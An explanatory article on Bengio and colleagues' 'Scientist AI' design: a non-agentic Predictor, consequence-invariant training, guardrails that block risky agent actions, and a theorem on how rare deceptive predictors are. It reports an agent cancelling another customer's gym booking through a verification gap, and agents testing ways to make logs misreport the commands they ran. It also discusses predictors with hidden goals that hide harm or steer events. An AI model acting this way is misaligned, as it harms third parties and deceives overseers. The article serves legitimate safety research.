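For the drug, the Explainer might generate the statement "this drug blocks an enzyme that the liver needs". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a 30 per cent probability of being true, and estimates the chance of liver damage at 60 per cent if it is true and 5 per cent if it is false. The overall chance of liver damage is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, or 21.5 per cent. In practice, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results.

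The Explainer can generate a false or irrelevant statement, but it can't make the Predictor assign it a high probability. A person can also read the statements and question any step. The statements' probabilities enter directly into the calculation of the answer, whereas the reasoning an ordinary language model writes before it answers may not have determined its answer.

### Training without regard to consequences

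A predictor could still acquire something like a goal if training rewarded the effects of its answers. Suppose a developer publishes economic forecasts from several versions of a model, waits a year, and keeps the most accurate version. A version whose forecasts made the economy more predictable would have an advantage, even though the developer didn't intend to reward that effect.

*Consequence invariance* rules out such feedback. Training compares the Predictor only with the posterior for a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published answers must not influence its updates or which version is chosen. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and the developer can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run.

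Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. It then has no way to favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

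Their example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Publishing a forecast changes the odds, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent becomes accurate once published. If the Predictor gives "up" a 60 per cent chance, the chance becomes 60 per cent. A predictor with a goal could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting "up" at 60 per cent whenever the number was below 5.

Consequence invariance prevents this because swapping up and down is one of the permitted reshufflings. If the Predictor gives "up" a 60 per cent chance at 3, it must give "down" a 60 per cent chance at −3, so it can't push the number towards 5 from both places. It could still push the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged, so the protection depends on which symmetries exist.

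A partly trained predictor makes uneven errors and will almost certainly break the symmetry, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every predictor it produces. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify that a developer met the requirement, because questioning the finished system doesn't reveal how the developer trained it.

### Blocking an agent's action

A developer could use the Predictor as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. In the design Bengio and colleagues describe, the guardrail identifies the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

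The check would have to catch actions like those in an incident that Lu and Bengio describe. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't verify who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't restore the reservation.

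Suppose a guardrail had checked that cancellation first, with a rule against taking another customer's place without their consent. The Predictor might consider two theories (the numbers are invented):

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses to cancel other people's bookings | 0.7 | 0% |
| The system accepts any cancellation | 0.3 | 95% |

The estimated probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5 per cent. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the guardrail would block the call because the weakness might exist, without first establishing whether it does. The agent could then tell the man that it had found no acceptable way to move him up.

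Unlike a shield, the Predictor doesn't need a formal model of the environment. It could therefore assess a website that nobody has modelled, but its learned estimates can be wrong.

The 2026 paper applies a similar test to the Predictor's own answers, since these can also cause harm. It compares the probability of a specified harm, H, when the system releases an answer and when it withholds it:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

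The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent has a Δ of about 2.3.

This comparison assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which may not be true. In Lu and Bengio's main example of a guardrail, an agent proposes to install a software patch. Installing it could interrupt an essential service, but leaving it out would keep a known weakness open. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

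The guardrail also needs an accurate description of the action. Investigators found that about 7 per cent of the agents they examined after the Hugging Face incident had tested ways to make a log show a different command from the one the agent had run. Lu and Bengio suggest a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. They present the Predictor as one layer of protection, alongside limits on permissions and independent checks.

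### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

If the Predictor were deceptive, it could rate its own harmful answers as safe. The 2026 paper therefore examines how likely training is to produce a *dangerous* predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level even with the guardrail in place.

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors. One example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of people who were well when they started using it. To let this happen, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. Suppose that 1 per cent of predictors with the same training loss would make any given one of these errors, and that the errors were independent. The share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would then be

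0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real errors could be far from independent, because one mistaken belief (for example, that constant flattery is harmless) could cause thousands of them at once. The researchers accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare too.

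They also expect deception to be hard to sustain, because training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A predictor that falsely judged a reply to be safe would have to give matching answers when someone rephrased the question, translated it or asked about related facts. If the Explainer were used, the false conclusion would also have to fit the probabilities of all the statements supporting it. Staying consistent across thousands of queries while remaining accurate about everything else would require a very particular pattern of errors.

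### What the theorem proves

The theorem sorts predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

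The proof is short because the bound follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part is showing that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that coordinated errors are rare, and for a small C that consequence-invariant training has no direct signal favouring such errors. But training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they tended to share a feature that the training method produces.

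Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. A network with random weights is almost never as accurate as a trained one, so researchers can't estimate R for accurate predictors by sampling untrained networks. They could instead search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

A simpler result, which does not depend on C or R, covers the limit of unlimited computing power. The posterior is the only predictor with zero loss, so if training succeeds, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its risk approaches the posterior's. The claim that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computation rests on this result. But any real training run stops before the limit, and the Predictor might be dangerous at that point. Only the theorem, with its extra assumption about C, covers such predictors.

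### When an honest predictor is not safe enough

Even a perfect copy of the posterior is safe only if the total risk from all the answers the posterior would release stays below the acceptable level, a condition called *guardrail adequacy*. Bengio and colleagues assume this condition and say that developers must check it for each use.

The guardrail doesn't ensure this by itself, because it checks one answer at a time. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system produces 50 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. All 50 would pass. If these increases add up, they raise the log-odds by 4.5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 90. A developer could set a limit on the total risk, but would first have to show how the risks of separate answers combine.

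The posterior can also miss a danger because the dataset contains too little information about it. The theorem does not cover this case because it measures harm by the posterior's estimates. It also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

People still have to define the harm. The 2026 paper concedes that a definition that a powerful optimiser could not exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that the definition does not have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This argument is more convincing for the Predictor, which has no incentive to exploit gaps in the definition, than for a guardrail on a capable agent that may be looking for them.

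### Predictions that change what they predict

A published prediction can make itself true. If the system announced a 90 per cent chance that a bank would fail, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announced 5 per cent, they might stay calm. Both forecasts could be accurate once people had seen them. A forecast q is consistent in this sense when

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

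where "do" means that the system takes the action, so the Predictor has to account for its effects.

When several forecasts are consistent, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. A predictor with hidden goals could use this freedom to influence events. In this design, the choice is instead made by the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. The scaffold might choose the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest.

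The system still influences the world when it publishes the calmer forecast, but people can inspect why it chose that forecast. Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but the forecast may be wrong once someone publishes it.

Contradictory questions leave the predictor a similar freedom in how it answers. If a query's context has a probability of zero, the conditional probability is undefined, so training does not favour any particular answer. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would reject such queries.

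### The state of the evidence

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so there are no results to compare with the recovery tests on GRAM or the attacks on CaMeL. Its only figures for the rarity of dangerous predictors are illustrative. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed to earlier work in which neural networks learned to sample causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Those theories covered narrow domains and were short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to handle. Their proposal left open how to scale up these methods.

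Several of the assumptions could be tested on existing models. Researchers could check whether a model distinguishes "the product is safe" from "the company said the product is safe", and whether its probabilities stay the same when they translate or rephrase a question. They could also fine-tune an ordinary language model on contextualised data and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. For the full design, they would have to train a model from scratch, because an ordinary model has already learned to imitate people.

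The 2025 plan includes a short-term version made by fine-tuning an existing model to explain and estimate risks. This version would be much easier to build, but its safety assurances are weaker.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, and adding the result to the next query. The user could also ask how to design a weapon. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, but they say security measures, laws and international agreements are needed too.

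The 2026 guarantee does not cover misuse. Someone who stole the weights could run the Predictor without its guardrail. To protect against that, a developer would also have to limit what the Predictor knows, for example by filtering its training data.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a critique from outside LawZero, applies theorems about the limits of filtering to the 2025 proposal and concludes that a Scientist AI cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. According to the critique, it is also unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is just as capable, or why a second Scientist AI would be needed to check the first if the design makes the first one trustworthy.

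The 2025 proposal accepts part of the first point, since it requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. It proposes guarding agents because companies may build them despite the risks. A second Scientist AI is also useful if the first is honest but a user asks it for something harmful. But equal capability is a demanding requirement, because a developer would have to build a Predictor that matched the best agents without the reinforcement learning that helped make those agents capable.

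### Whether useful work needs agency

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can contribute to research without acting, although much of the work people want from AI involves running experiments, using tools and responding to results. The predictor can weigh competing theories and suggest experiments for people to carry out. It would favour experiments with a high *information gain*, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that settles which is correct has an information gain of one bit, and an experiment for which both predict the same result has a gain of zero.

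For other work, the scaffold can search databases or run programs under explicit rules. Tool use is acceptable if it reduces the error in the current answer and does not train the Predictor to influence events. The whole system may then be an agent, but its goals are written in code that people can read. The 2026 guarantee does not cover such systems, whose safety Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

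This reply is plausible for protein research or forecasting, where a good estimate is most of what the user needs. It is less convincing for work such as debugging a large program, which can take hundreds of small decisions. A scaffold that makes those decisions by fixed rules may program poorly, and if it uses an ordinary AI agent instead, safety depends on the guardrail again.

### Goals inside the predictor

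Training might also produce a predictor that pursues a hidden goal that nobody rewarded. Part of the 2025 reply is that the prior favors theories with shorter descriptions. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate plan would need many more bits. Planning would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

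The argument about description length applies to theories of the world, but a hidden goal could instead be in the neural network's weights, a possibility the 2026 paper addresses separately. The posterior may contain theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, and if the evidence supported such a theory, the estimated risk of harm should rise. A malicious process in the weights would be a departure from the posterior. To cause the kind of harm the theorem covers, it would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or produce the coordinated errors that the researchers expect to be rare.

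That reply depends on the unproven claim that C and R are small. People can read the Explainer's statements but not everything the network computes, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the network may hold information it can't put into words. They say the general problem of finding out what a model knows is only partly solved. They argue that their guarantee doesn't depend on a full solution, because a hidden process matters only if it changes the Predictor's answers enough to cause harm.
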